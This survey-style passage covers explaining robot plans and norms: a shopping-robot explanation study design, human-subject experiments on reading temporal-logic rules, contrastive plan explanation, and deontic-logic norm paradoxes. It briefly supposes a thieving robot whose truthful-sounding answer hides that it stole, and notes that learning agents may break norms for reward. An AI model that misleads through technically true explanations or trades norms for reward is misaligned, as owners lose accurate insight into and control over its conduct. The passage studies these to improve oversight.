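The shopping robot's violation costs could serve as the values. Because the robot never trades thefts against missing items, researchers would have to keep the two numbers separate rather than average them. For example, predicting the watch in the second shop is an error of one missing item, while predicting ten thefts in the first is an error counted in thefts.

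Common sense is a bigger obstacle, because most people expect a shopping robot not to steal and could predict much of its behaviour without reading an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list easy guessing among the weaknesses of asking people to predict an agent's next action. To measure how well people can guess, one group could read only a list of the robot's actions. Another group could read placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study that wrote its placebos mainly by restating facts from the instructions, and concludes that researchers should not rely on subjective ratings without objective measures.

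The thieving robot would be an even harder test, and it would also test trust. Asked why it left with something it had not paid for, it could truthfully reply that the alternative would have broken more important rules, because without stealing it could have brought back only one item. In the content baseline, the honest robot gives the same answer word for word. The full system would also reveal that the "more important" rule was the order to fetch things. If the full system's explanations work, its readers should predict more thefts from the thieving robot than from the honest one and trust it less, and both differences should be larger than among readers of the content baseline.

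To test the algorithm itself, researchers would have to keep the English the same and change the alternative trip. One group could read that the robot might have left with everything by stealing one item and buying the other, which is the best alternative the planner can find. Another could read that it might have stolen both. Both groups would then predict what the robot would do if its owner made leaving with both items the most important rule. The robot would still pay for one item, which people who had read about the double theft would have less reason to expect.

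## Whether people can check temporal-logic rules

The shopping robot can state its rules as well as explain its actions. Before a trip, an owner could hear its rule against taking unpaid goods out of the store and use that to decide whether to send the robot. Engineers often recommend temporal logic for this kind of check, arguing that people can read a list of rules but not the inside of a neural network.

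Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence behind this recommendation. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable to people. Three cited social science research in support. None of the 25 reported an experiment in which anyone other than the authors tried to interpret the rules.

### Does the rule guarantee a win?

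Siu and colleagues then ran such an experiment with 62 adults. They recruited from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each participant judged 30 cases of capture the flag, played on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification, which is a set of rules that blue's moves would obey, and chose one of three answers:

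- The specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because some plan obeys it and still loses.

The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical conditions to LTL. An STL rule can require, for example, that blue's horizontal position stay below 3 from step 0 to step 5.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

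People did tend to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous mistake, because the person approves a robot that can fail.

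Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as English text or as a decision tree. Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats, though they do not report the accuracy for each. Participants tended to prefer the English, so their preference is a poor guide to how well they understood, as with the ratings of the shopping robot's intelligibility. The English version replaced the symbols with words and indented the nested conditions, but it kept the formula's structure. This made it closer to the shopping robot's surface baseline than to the sentences of its clause builder, so more natural sentences might help more. Still, the result suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty.

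Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to give slightly more correct answers (a correlation of .28). The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were more confident when they were right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation. A designer who asks an expert to approve a robot's rules therefore learns little from the expert's confidence.

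### Showing one's work

Perhaps people judge specifications badly because they don't work through enough examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an enemy. Each person judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid.

A control group judged whether a specification was valid without having to draw trajectories. A second group had to draw three trajectories that obeyed the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. A third group did the same, but a program rejected any trajectory that broke the rules.

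| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw trajectories | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw trajectories, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = .453). With about fifteen people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of five points. The figures exclude eight people who gave up and four who thought aloud, whom Hurley and colleagues analysed separately. The overall accuracy of 65% is not an improvement on the 45% in the earlier experiment, because the game was different and guesses were more likely to be right.

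The drawings suggest why the exercise helped so little. About a third (34%) of the trajectories people drew without feedback broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly judged it valid were *more* likely to have drawn trajectories that obeyed it than people who judged it correctly. They had found three real ways to win, but a single way to lose would have shown that the specification was invalid. One participant had the better method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

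### One trip or every trip

Both experiments set a harder task than following the answer to a "why" question. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that a person validating a specification has to foresee all of its consequences. They also used rules about fixed squares on the grid and avoided rules such as "stay more than two squares from the enemy", which would have made the task trivial. The ban on shoplifting is more like these easy rules, since it almost names the offence it is meant to prevent.

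Even so, an owner who approves the ban before a trip has to think of its loopholes. If the robot could also pass things through a window, it could hand the watch to someone outside and leave empty-handed without breaking the rule. An owner who asks after the trip why the robot didn't bring the watch only has to compare the real trip with the alternative the robot describes and see that the alternative includes a theft, because the planner has already searched the other trips.

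The two experiments therefore apply to people who approve a robot's rules in advance. They don't show how many people would understand an explanation afterwards, because no participant heard one. "Suppose" questions fall somewhere between these two cases. Each answer describes a single trip, which is easy to judge, but the owner still has to think of the right thing to suppose.

### Two common misreadings

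To check even one trip against a rule, a person has to know what the rule means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began to study whether people understand LTL (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) after two of them heard a speaker on robot planning explain it incorrectly and nobody noticed. They tested students from a university logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of LTL. Both groups made the two mistakes below, the first of which is applied here to the shop. In each sequence, the last state repeats forever.

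| Formula | Sequence | Common expectation | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬leftStore U bought(glasses) | The robot is in the store and has not bought the glasses at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3 | satisfied | violated |
| F (red ∧ X G ¬red) | A red light is on, off, on, off | violated | satisfied |

In the first row, the robot stays in the store, as the rule requires, but never buys anything. This breaks the rule because "until" in LTL means that the second condition must come true at some point. Many people think it is enough for the first condition to hold forever. About half of a class of 57 students made this mistake, as did nine of the eleven students in a later group.

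The formula in the second row is a common wrong answer when people are asked to write a rule that the red light is on in exactly one state. It requires only that the light is on at some moment and stays off afterward. The sequence satisfies it because the light is on at step 2 and then stays off, even though it was also on at step 0. People who write this formula seem to assume that F refers to the *first* time the light is on. The correct formula, ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), also requires the light to be off before that moment. With the faulty version, a robot meant to charge its owner's card exactly once could charge it twice.

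English can also suggest more than the logic requires. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on this research (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most listeners would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but a plain "until" formula allows it to keep running. If designers add "until" to the shopping robot's clause builder, owners may expect behavior that the rules do not guarantee.

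### Reading, matching and writing

How often people make mistakes with a formula depends on the task. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) gave several tasks to 24 researchers, most of them attending a symposium on temporal logic, and to 31 students who had only a textbook to learn from. The researchers' questions also covered the version of LTL for sequences that end, so the two columns of error rates are not directly comparable.

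| Task | Researchers' errors | Beginners' errors | Corresponding use of a robot's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a sequence satisfies a formula | 8% | 27% | checking whether one trip broke a rule |
| Describe a formula in English | 20% | 48% | finding out what a rule says |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 34% | 66% | giving the robot a new rule |

The shopping robot does all three tasks itself, so these error rates apply mainly to the engineers who build and test such programs, and to owners of robots that display raw formulas. They don't measure how often an owner would misunderstand the robot's English.

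Siu and colleagues reanalysed the sequence-checking answers from the 2022 study and found that people were better at recognising sequences that satisfied a formula than sequences that violated it. This resembles the bias towards answering "valid" in the capture-the-flag experiment. If the same bias affects spoken rules, owners who check a trip themselves will tend to overlook violations, so they would do better to ask the robot which rules it broke.

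Rules for trips that end are also difficult to check because "next" then requires another step to exist. Suppose a rule requires that whenever the light is on, it must be off at the next step and on again at the one after. Once the light comes on, it has to come on again every two steps, so a trip that ends can satisfy the rule only if the light never comes on. Seven answers in the 2024 study did not account for this, including one from the symposium.

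### Newer evidence, and judging examples

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent data from a free online LTL tutor. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake, behind 29% of the wrong answers, was to assume an "always" that the formula did not contain. In the shop, holding(watch) → F bought(watch) can be misread as requiring the robot to pay for the watch if it picks it up. Without a G in front, the formula applies only to step 0, when the robot is holding nothing, so it allows any trip. A parser that takes spoken rules has to add this "always", since people seldom say it.

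The tutor's results confirm that known mistakes persist, but they are not an independent replication. Its wrong answer options come from the existing catalogue of misconceptions, so it is unlikely to reveal new ones. It also selects questions based on each learner's earlier errors, which affects the percentages.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface that lets people with no training in logic build LTL queries about an agent's behaviour. They generally chose suitable queries and understood the output, though some had trouble with the constraints. But asking about particular behaviour requires much less foresight than approving a rule. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* considers helping people with notes that link each part of a formula to the original sentence, and with diagrams that show the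 formula as a timeline.

People can also judge examples without seeing a formula. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) present PICK, a tool that helps users choose among candidate formulas a language model has proposed for an English sentence. PICK finds sequences that satisfy one candidate and violate another, and asks the user whether each sequence is acceptable. For "exactly once", the sequence on, off, on, off would expose the faulty formula. Asking about sequences worked significantly better than showing users the candidates. Participants in the LTL experiment, who knew essentially nothing about the logic, judged a median of 13 sequences when there were nine candidates and 8 when there were three.

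*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses a similar method to learn a formula from scratch. In its main example, a user rejects the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver", which rules out the program's current guess. The paper calls temporal logic "a compact and interpretable language", although its method is for users who cannot write it.

The shopping robot could use such examples when it receives a new rule. If it can't tell whether "leave with everything" allows two trips, it could describe carrying the items out one at a time and ask whether that is acceptable. The owner's answer would show which rule they meant, but not whether the rule is a good one, because an owner who has never thought of the window won't object to a rule that lets the robot use it. To find that loophole, the planner would have to search for trips that obey the rule and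 show the owner the strangest ones, much as Hurley and colleagues suggest for their own specifications.

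## Planners that answer by trying the questioner's alternative

Other planners, like the shopping robot, answer "why" questions by planning again, but they don't use ranked rules. They compare the old and new plans by time, cost or goals achieved, so a typical answer is that the alternative would have taken longer. Benjamin Krarup, Senka Krivic and colleagues describe such a system in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, the paper that criticised the shopping robot for choosing the foil itself.

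### What people ask about a plan

To find out which questions the system should handle, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms.

| Question | Times asked | What the new plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Why do A, rather than not do it? | 75 | leave A out |
| Why do A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | do B there instead |
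| Why not do A? | 17 | include A |
| Why do A before B, rather than after? | 10 | reverse the order |
| Why do A outside this period? | 6 | do A only within the period |
| Why do A now, rather than so much earlier or later? | 6 | move A by at least that much |
| Why not do A in this period? | 2 | do A at least once within the period |

Most often, the questioner names no B, and the foil is that A doesn't happen. The shopping robot already accepts questions like this, so the criticism of it matters less in practice than it first appears.

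### From a question to a second plan

The paper's main example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it can't set one up while holding a pallet. Only one robot fits at a shelf. In the planner's solution, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and moves aside to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets.

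A user notices that Tom goes right past pallet 2 and asks why Tom doesn't load it. The system answers in five steps:

1. The user picks a question form from a menu and fills in the action, "Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6".
2. The program adds a new fact to the planning model, "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6". The fact is false at the start, and only that action makes it true.
3. The program adds the fact to the goal, and the original planner solves the changed problem.
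4. A separate program checks that the new plan also works in the original model.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences in colour.

To forbid an action, the program adds a fact to the planning problem. The fact is true at the start, the action makes it false, and the goal requires it to be true at the end. Planning researchers call this kind of rewriting compilation. It works without any changes to the planner.

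| | Original plan | Plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | sets up shelves 6 and 1, moves to shelf 2 | sets up shelves 6 and 1, returns to 6, delivers pallet 2 |
| Jerry | delivers both pallets | waits at shelf 5, delivers pallet 1 |
| Pallet 1 arrives after | 12.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| Pallet 2 arrives after | 20.0 minutes | 20.5 minutes |
| Cost (total time) | 20.0 minutes | 23.5 minutes |

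The user's suggestion would therefore take 3.5 minutes longer, but the user has to work out why from the timetable. Jerry is held up because the model counts shelf 6 as occupied until Tom reaches shelf 1, four minutes after leaving. If the model freed the shelf as soon as Tom left, Jerry could finish at 19.5 minutes and the whole plan would take 20.5, so most of the delay comes from this detail of the model. The answer accurately reflects the planner's decision, but someone who knows the real warehouse might reasonably reject it.

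The user might also ask why Tom makes his last drive, to shelf 2, which looks pointless because nothing happens there. To answer, the planner has to find a plan that leaves the drive out. Without the drive, Tom blocks Jerry's way to shelf 1, and the best plan the planner finds is again the one in which Tom delivers pallet 2.

### Suggestions that the planner follows too literally

A planner can satisfy a constraint without properly testing the user's idea. When the user asks why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the planner returns a plan in which Tom sets it up but nobody uses it. This plan takes 23.0 minutes, so the user learns only that setting up an unused shelf adds three minutes.

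Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter compilation, in which a chain of effects must lead from the suggested action to one of the goals. The planner then has Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, and the plan takes 29.0 minutes. Setting up the shelf is now necessary for putting the pallet down, but the plan would still work without the whole detour. They leave open how to make a planner use a suggestion purposefully and whether users always want that.

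To answer "Why A here rather than B?", the program keeps the original plan up to that moment, carries out B instead, and plans again from there. Suppose the user asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 on arrival instead of loading pallet 2. Jerry is already carrying pallet 1 by then, so if Tom loads pallet 2, both robots are carrying pallets. No shelf is ready, and neither robot can prepare one. The planner finds no way to finish, which fully answers the user's question.

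### When the alternative is better

Unlike the shopping robot, planners for larger problems often return the best plan they can find in the time available, so a question can lead them to a better one. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 randomly generated questions on 12 planning problems. The planner failed to answer 86 of them within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. In one problem, the original plan took 256 units of time, and the planner found one 85 units shorter after the program added a constraint. A constraint can't create new solutions, so the planner must have missed this plan the first time.

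The user can adopt the better plan, which is why Krarup and colleagues describe the exchange as a negotiation. But the planner can miss a good version of the user's alternative, so a slower second plan is weaker evidence than the shopping robot's answer, which comes from a search for the best alternative under the robot's rules.

### Costs instead of norms

The warehouse answer explains Tom's behaviour without citing a norm. This planner must satisfy every goal and every condition on actions, and it chooses the lowest-cost plan that does so. If a designer put the shop into this system and made "no theft" a goal, a question about leaving with everything would produce no plan. The owner would hear that the alternative was impossible, whereas the shopping robot can describe the theft it would involve. If the designer instead gave theft a high cost, the planner would find a plan for leaving with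 everything, but its total cost would combine the penalty for theft with the time lost.

In 2020, Krarup, Krivic and others extended the approach to norms by adding a module that takes a moral principle and ethical information about actions and outcomes. The module reports whether each plan is permissible under that principle and why. The user can then compare plans by their ethics as well as their cost.

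### Did the comparison help?

Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to use the system until they were satisfied that they understood the warehouse plan. Ten saw two plans with the coloured comparison and highlighted costs, and the other ten saw the same plans without them. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second. The first group also asked more questions, an average of 5.1 against 3.7.

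The reported p-value, about one in ten million, exaggerates the strength of this result. With 20 people, the reported test statistic (t = 5.57) would give a p-value of about three in 100,000. The published figure is consistent with a test that treated roughly 160 ratings, eight per person, as though each came from a different person. The study also tested only the effect of highlighting, since both groups received alternative plans. It did not test participants' understanding.

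Some participants wanted reasons as well as differences. One expected the system to show "the logic behind the reason" for an action, and another wanted the explanation as a sentence. Users choose questions from menus and get timetables as answers, so the system avoids most of the translation errors described earlier, but users have to interpret the timetables themselves.

### Which rules matter at this moment?

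A comparison of whole plans is a clumsy way to find out why a robot is waiting outside a door. Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, instead give each LTL rule a status at every step of a finished trajectory:

- Active: the trajectory keeps the rule, any condition in the rule is met, and what happens from this step on still matters to it.
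- Satisfied: this is the last step at which the rule is active.
- Inactive: the trajectory keeps the rule, but the rule demands nothing now, because the agent has already fulfilled it or nothing has triggered it.
- Violated: the trajectory breaks the rule. The rule then has this status at every step, even those before the offence.

In one example, a robot crosses a muddy yard and goes into a house. Its twelve steps, numbered from 0, are grass, grass, mud, grass, grass, doormat, grass, grass, door, floor, floor, sink. The door counts as both inside and outside. One rule requires the robot, if it gets muddy, to stay outside until it has wiped itself on the mat. This rule is written G(muddy → (¬inside W wiped)), where W, "weak until", works like "until" but doesn't require the second condition ever to come true. Another rule requires the robot to wash at some point if it ever goes inside.

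| Requirement | Counting from step | Active | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay outside until wiped | 2 | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| Eventually be inside | 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| Eventually wash | 0 | 0 to 11 | 11 |
| Never enter a wall | 0 | 0 to 11 | 11 |

At step 4, the requirement in the first row keeps the robot from heading indoors. By step 7 that requirement is inactive, so the robot is free to enter.

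The table is useful partly because its first three rows are parts of rules. The whole rule about mud is active from beginning to end, so its status gives the user no information about step 4. The rule about washing is inactive from step 1 onwards because its condition and consequence are both already true of the trajectory as seen from step 0, even though the robot doesn't wash until step 11. Brindise and Langbort acknowledge that this is not intuitive.

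The starting step also matters and is easy to get wrong. The paper's walk-through gives "eventually be inside" as inactive when counted from step 9, but by the paper's definition it should be satisfied, since the robot is inside at that step.

The method is more impressive with many rules. Brindise and Langbort made up three trips by a self-driving car with 21 rules. The car moves left and slows down in every trip, but the statuses single out a different set of rules each time. In one trip the car is about to turn left on its way to a petrol station, in another it has to merge near road works, and in the third another vehicle has come too close in front.

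These answers are weaker evidence of why the agent acted than the planner's answers are, because Brindise and Langbort treat the agent as a black box and supply the rules themselves. A satisfied rule shows only that the behaviour fits the rule, and the car might have slowed down for another reason. They report no test on users.

### What do these plans have in common?

Sometimes the question is about a pattern, such as how one team's plans differ from another's. In *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, Kim and colleagues (2019) define a contrastive explanation as a formula that one set of plans satisfies and the other doesn't. They score a formula by the share of plans it puts in the correct set.

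Suppose ten shopping robots paid before leaving and ten left without paying. The formula for "if the robot leaves, it has paid earlier" separates the two groups perfectly. If a faulty sensor missed one of the payments, the formula would still classify 19 of the 20 trips correctly. Some earlier programs look only for formulas that fit every example, so errors like this can make them fail. Kim and colleagues' method accepts near-perfect formulas and returns several.

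The search is large even though the formulas come from a short list of templates, such as "always p", "eventually p" and "if p occurs, q occurred before". With ten basic facts, a template with two places can be filled in 100 ways. The program can join any selection of these with "and", which gives 2¹⁰⁰ candidates for that template alone. It therefore samples formulas by their probability, using Bayes' theorem to combine how well a formula separates the plans with how plausible it was beforehand. Each additional clause makes a formula less plausible, and the designer can give extra weight to particular templates or facts.

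Kim and colleagues write that LTL translates straightforwardly into natural language. With so few templates, a designer could write a good sentence for each, but the shopping robot's clause builder suggests that translating LTL in general is not straightforward.

It is harder to know whether the formula gives the reason for the difference. If the ten honest robots also happened to be the only ones that picked up the glasses, "eventually holds the glasses" would separate the trips just as well. The designer's weights would then determine which formula the user saw first. The problem would be worse if someone used the method to summarise the two warehouse plans, because very many formulas can separate just two plans.

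In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) define sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for systems that respond continuously to their surroundings. They then give both a more general symbolic form, and they have built a prototype.

### Why can't it be done?

The shopping robot can report that an alternative was impossible but not why. Raman, Lignos and colleagues had already worked on this problem with a hospital robot assistant in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2013). Their system turns English instructions into a formal specification and tries to build a controller, a program guaranteed to satisfy the specification. If no such controller exists, the system helps the user find a succinct cause in the instructions. For example, a robot might have orders to take meals to every patient and never to enter a public room,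 when the only way to one patient is through the lobby. A useful answer names only those two orders.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use a general version of this idea. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that the planner cannot achieve together, though it could achieve the rest if the user dropped any one. A minimal correction is a set of goals that the user could give up to make the rest possible, with none given up needlessly. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they form the only minimal conflict, and the parent can resolve it by giving up either one.

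Every correction contains at least one goal from every conflict, since otherwise that conflict would remain. Fionda and colleagues define two kinds of explanation, which are related in the same way.

In the shop, the three requirements "fetch the glasses", "fetch the watch" and "don't steal" form a single conflict, and giving up any one of them resolves it. This describes the owner's situation well, but it doesn't rank the three options as the robot's priorities do. It also leaves out the budget, because that is a fact about the world and not a goal. For the robot to answer "because I had only enough money for one", the designer would have to include the budget in what the explanation can drop.

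### A language model in front of the planner

Fouilhé and colleagues let people ask about such conflicts in their own words. Their system runs OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in several roles. One copy suggests questions, because people in a pilot study often struggled to think of any. Another identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. The planning software then computes the answer, and a third copy puts it into English. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the software returns the set {match}, and the parent reads "You'd need to cancel the sports match." The interface first shows its interpretation of the question, so the parent can notice a misreading.

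They argue that language models can't reliably handle complex planning alone, so they don't use one to plan. That reason is becoming outdated. One of the two studies they cite for it, from November 2025, is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A better reason is that a search with a precise definition of success finds the conflicts, so the answer doesn't depend on the language model's account of its own reasoning.

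In the user study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon from 19 goals of different value, with 224 conflicts among the goals. They had 15 minutes and earned a bonus for a valuable plan. About half typed questions or clicked on suggestions, and the language model answered. The rest chose questions from a fixed list and received ready-made sentences as answers, based on the same calculations.

| Result | Language model (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
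|---|---|---|
| Average value of best plan (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 people | 9 people |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in value is not significant, and the scores varied enough that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about two. Yet people rated the language-model version as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. The studies of ratings and predictions also found better impressions without measurably better performance.

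The smaller number of questions doesn't mean that people explored less, because a single question such as "Can I enforce any other goals?" made the system check every remaining goal. Each person's questions led to an average of 41.7 checks. In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to make better plans (a correlation of .33), but the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that active users gain most from conversation, but the reason may instead be that more capable or motivated people asked more questions.

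Every group in the study received explanations, because an earlier experiment had found explanations of goal conflicts more effective than no explanations. The study also switched off the part that translates new goals into temporal logic, so that everyone worked on the same problem. The results therefore don't measure the errors that this translation tends to introduce into formulas.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the system identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most mistakes led to an unnecessary request for clarification or to a reply without a new calculation. They did not measure whether the English answers were accurate. When there are hundreds of conflicts, the language model has to select and summarise, and it can leave out an option the user would have preferred.

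A program could catch some errors by comparing the goals in a reply with those in the formal answer, but it would also have to check how the reply connects them. If the only correction is to give up both shopping and the match, the reply "you could give up shopping or the match" includes the right goals but is wrong, because giving up only one isn't enough.

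## The taxi in a hurricane: explaining obligations that conflict

The shopping robot's norms are formulas in temporal logic, which describes what happens over time. But an obligation doesn't describe what happens, since people can fail to fulfil it. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argues that temporal logic may therefore be unsuitable for real-life norms. He supports this with a legal example in which a natural translation into linear temporal logic gives the wrong verdict.

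### A paradox about privacy

Governatori imagines a Privacy Act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Anyone who collects it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then realises its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. This excuses the offence of collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it also broke the law by collecting medical information, and it has no defence for that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

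Governatori translates the ban on collecting personal information as G ¬personal, "never collect personal information". Deontic logics, the logics of obligation and permission, usually define a permission as the absence of a ban. The negation of G ¬personal is F personal, so "permitted" becomes "eventually happens". He adds an operator, ⊗, for offences that a later act can make up for. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. The company satisfies all four resulting formulas.

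| Intended norm | Formula | Why the company satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Without an order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it | ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | it collects the information, then destroys it |
| With an order, you may collect personal information | order → F personal | it has no order |
| If you must not collect personal information, you must not collect medical information | G ¬personal → G ¬medical | it does collect personal information |
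| If you may collect personal information, you may collect medical information | F personal → F medical | it collects both |

The third formula should forbid collecting medical information whenever the ban on collecting personal information is in force. Instead, it applies only if the company *obeys* that ban, so the company can avoid the rule on medical information by breaking the ban. A program that relied on these formulas would report that the company had acted legally, and could explain that verdict only with bad reasons.

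### Repairing the formulas

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, because "permitted" obviously doesn't mean "will eventually happen". They use ordinary LTL to sort every possible course of events into one of three classes:

- Fully compliant: G (order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)). At every step, the company has an order or collects nothing.
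- Weakly compliant: F (¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G ((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G (¬order → ¬medical). The company illegally collects personal information but always destroys it later, and never illegally collects medical information.
- Violating: F (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy))). At some point, the company illegally collects medical information, or illegally collects personal information and never destroys it.

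The company in the example correctly falls into the last class. Governatori had already conceded that his paradox defeats only one translation. He objects that the alternatives require a person to work out what is legal before writing the formulas, so the logic does none of the legal reasoning.

The repaired formulas support his point. The Act makes the collection of medical information depend on *permission* to collect personal information, but the formulas mention only the court order. If parliament later allowed companies to collect personal information with the person's consent, it would need to change only the first section of the Act, but an engineer would have to rewrite all three formulas. A program that used these formulas could also tell the company that it had no court order, but not that the company lacked the permission on which the medical rule depends.

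A system that ranks or weighs violations can answer differently. For Governatori, norms differ from other constraints mainly in that breaking one does not produce a contradiction. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes an early planner, related to the shopping robot's, in which breaking a norm only adds a penalty. The formulas describe conduct, and the designer's weights determine how much each violation matters.

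In one of their examples, a cleaning robot finds broken glass in a room that a person might enter. The penalty is 1 for each time step the room stays dirty, 200 for damage to the robot, and 40,000 for an injury to a person. The person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass despite the damage to itself. If it can warn the person, who is on the phone, it interrupts the call and leaves the glass there permanently, for a penalty of about 104.

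That last choice depends on how much the robot discounts future violations. Permanent dirt carries a total penalty of only 100 because the robot counts each violation 1% less for every step it lies in the future. If the reduction were 0.1%, the penalty would be 1,000 and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that whether future wrongs should count for less is debatable.

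A designer could treat the Privacy Act in the same way, with a separate ban on collecting each kind of information without an order and another rule about destroying personal information. The company would then break both bans but follow the rule about destruction, which is the right verdict. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports that agents can learn to handle exceptions, and duties that arise from other violations, through penalties for violations combined with a version of LTL for finite sequences.

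Temporal logic can therefore produce the right behaviour in many of these cases, but it has more trouble representing the reasons for that behaviour. Neufeld (2024) notes in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that systems like Kasenberg and Scheutz's still cannot naturally express permissions that override bans, norms that depend on other norms, or rules that one thing counts as another. The shopping robot, for example, cannot represent a permission, so when its owner says "you may", it just deletes a ban.

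### Norms that depend on other norms

A deontic logic has operators for what an agent must, must not and may do, so its rules can refer to obligations as well as facts. They can therefore express contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force when the agent breaks another obligation. Neufeld gives the textbook example of a duty not to kill and a duty to kill gently if one does kill.

*Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* (Van Berkel and Straßer, 2024) uses a well-known puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Billie ought to go and help her neighbours. If she goes, she must tell them she is coming, and if she doesn't go, she must not tell them. Billie stays at home. Her duty to help seems to imply that she must tell them, but the fact that she is not going implies that she must not. In many deontic logics, a conflict between two obligations implies that everything is obligatory,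 so a program has to prevent that inference. Van Berkel and Straßer do this by setting aside norms that conflict with what Billie is doing. This removes her duty to help, and with it her duty to tell, so she must not tell her neighbours that she is coming.

Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are *regulative* norms. A *constitutive* norm has the form "X counts as Y in context C". Neufeld's example is a rule against violating patients' privacy. The rule doesn't mention files, so the program also needs a constitutive norm that opening a certain file counts as violating privacy. Philosophers call opening the file a brute fact and violating privacy an institutional fact.

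### A supervisor for a learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives rewards, and learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. It may learn to break norms whenever that earns more reward. In 2021, Neufeld, Governatori and two colleagues proposed controlling such an agent with a *normative supervisor*, a separate program that checks the agent's options as it acts. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes how the supervisor translates the agent's observations into facts, uses a theorem prover to derive the obligations that apply, and removes actions that don't comply. Unlike the shopping robot's planner, the supervisor needs no model of the environment to translate observations into facts.

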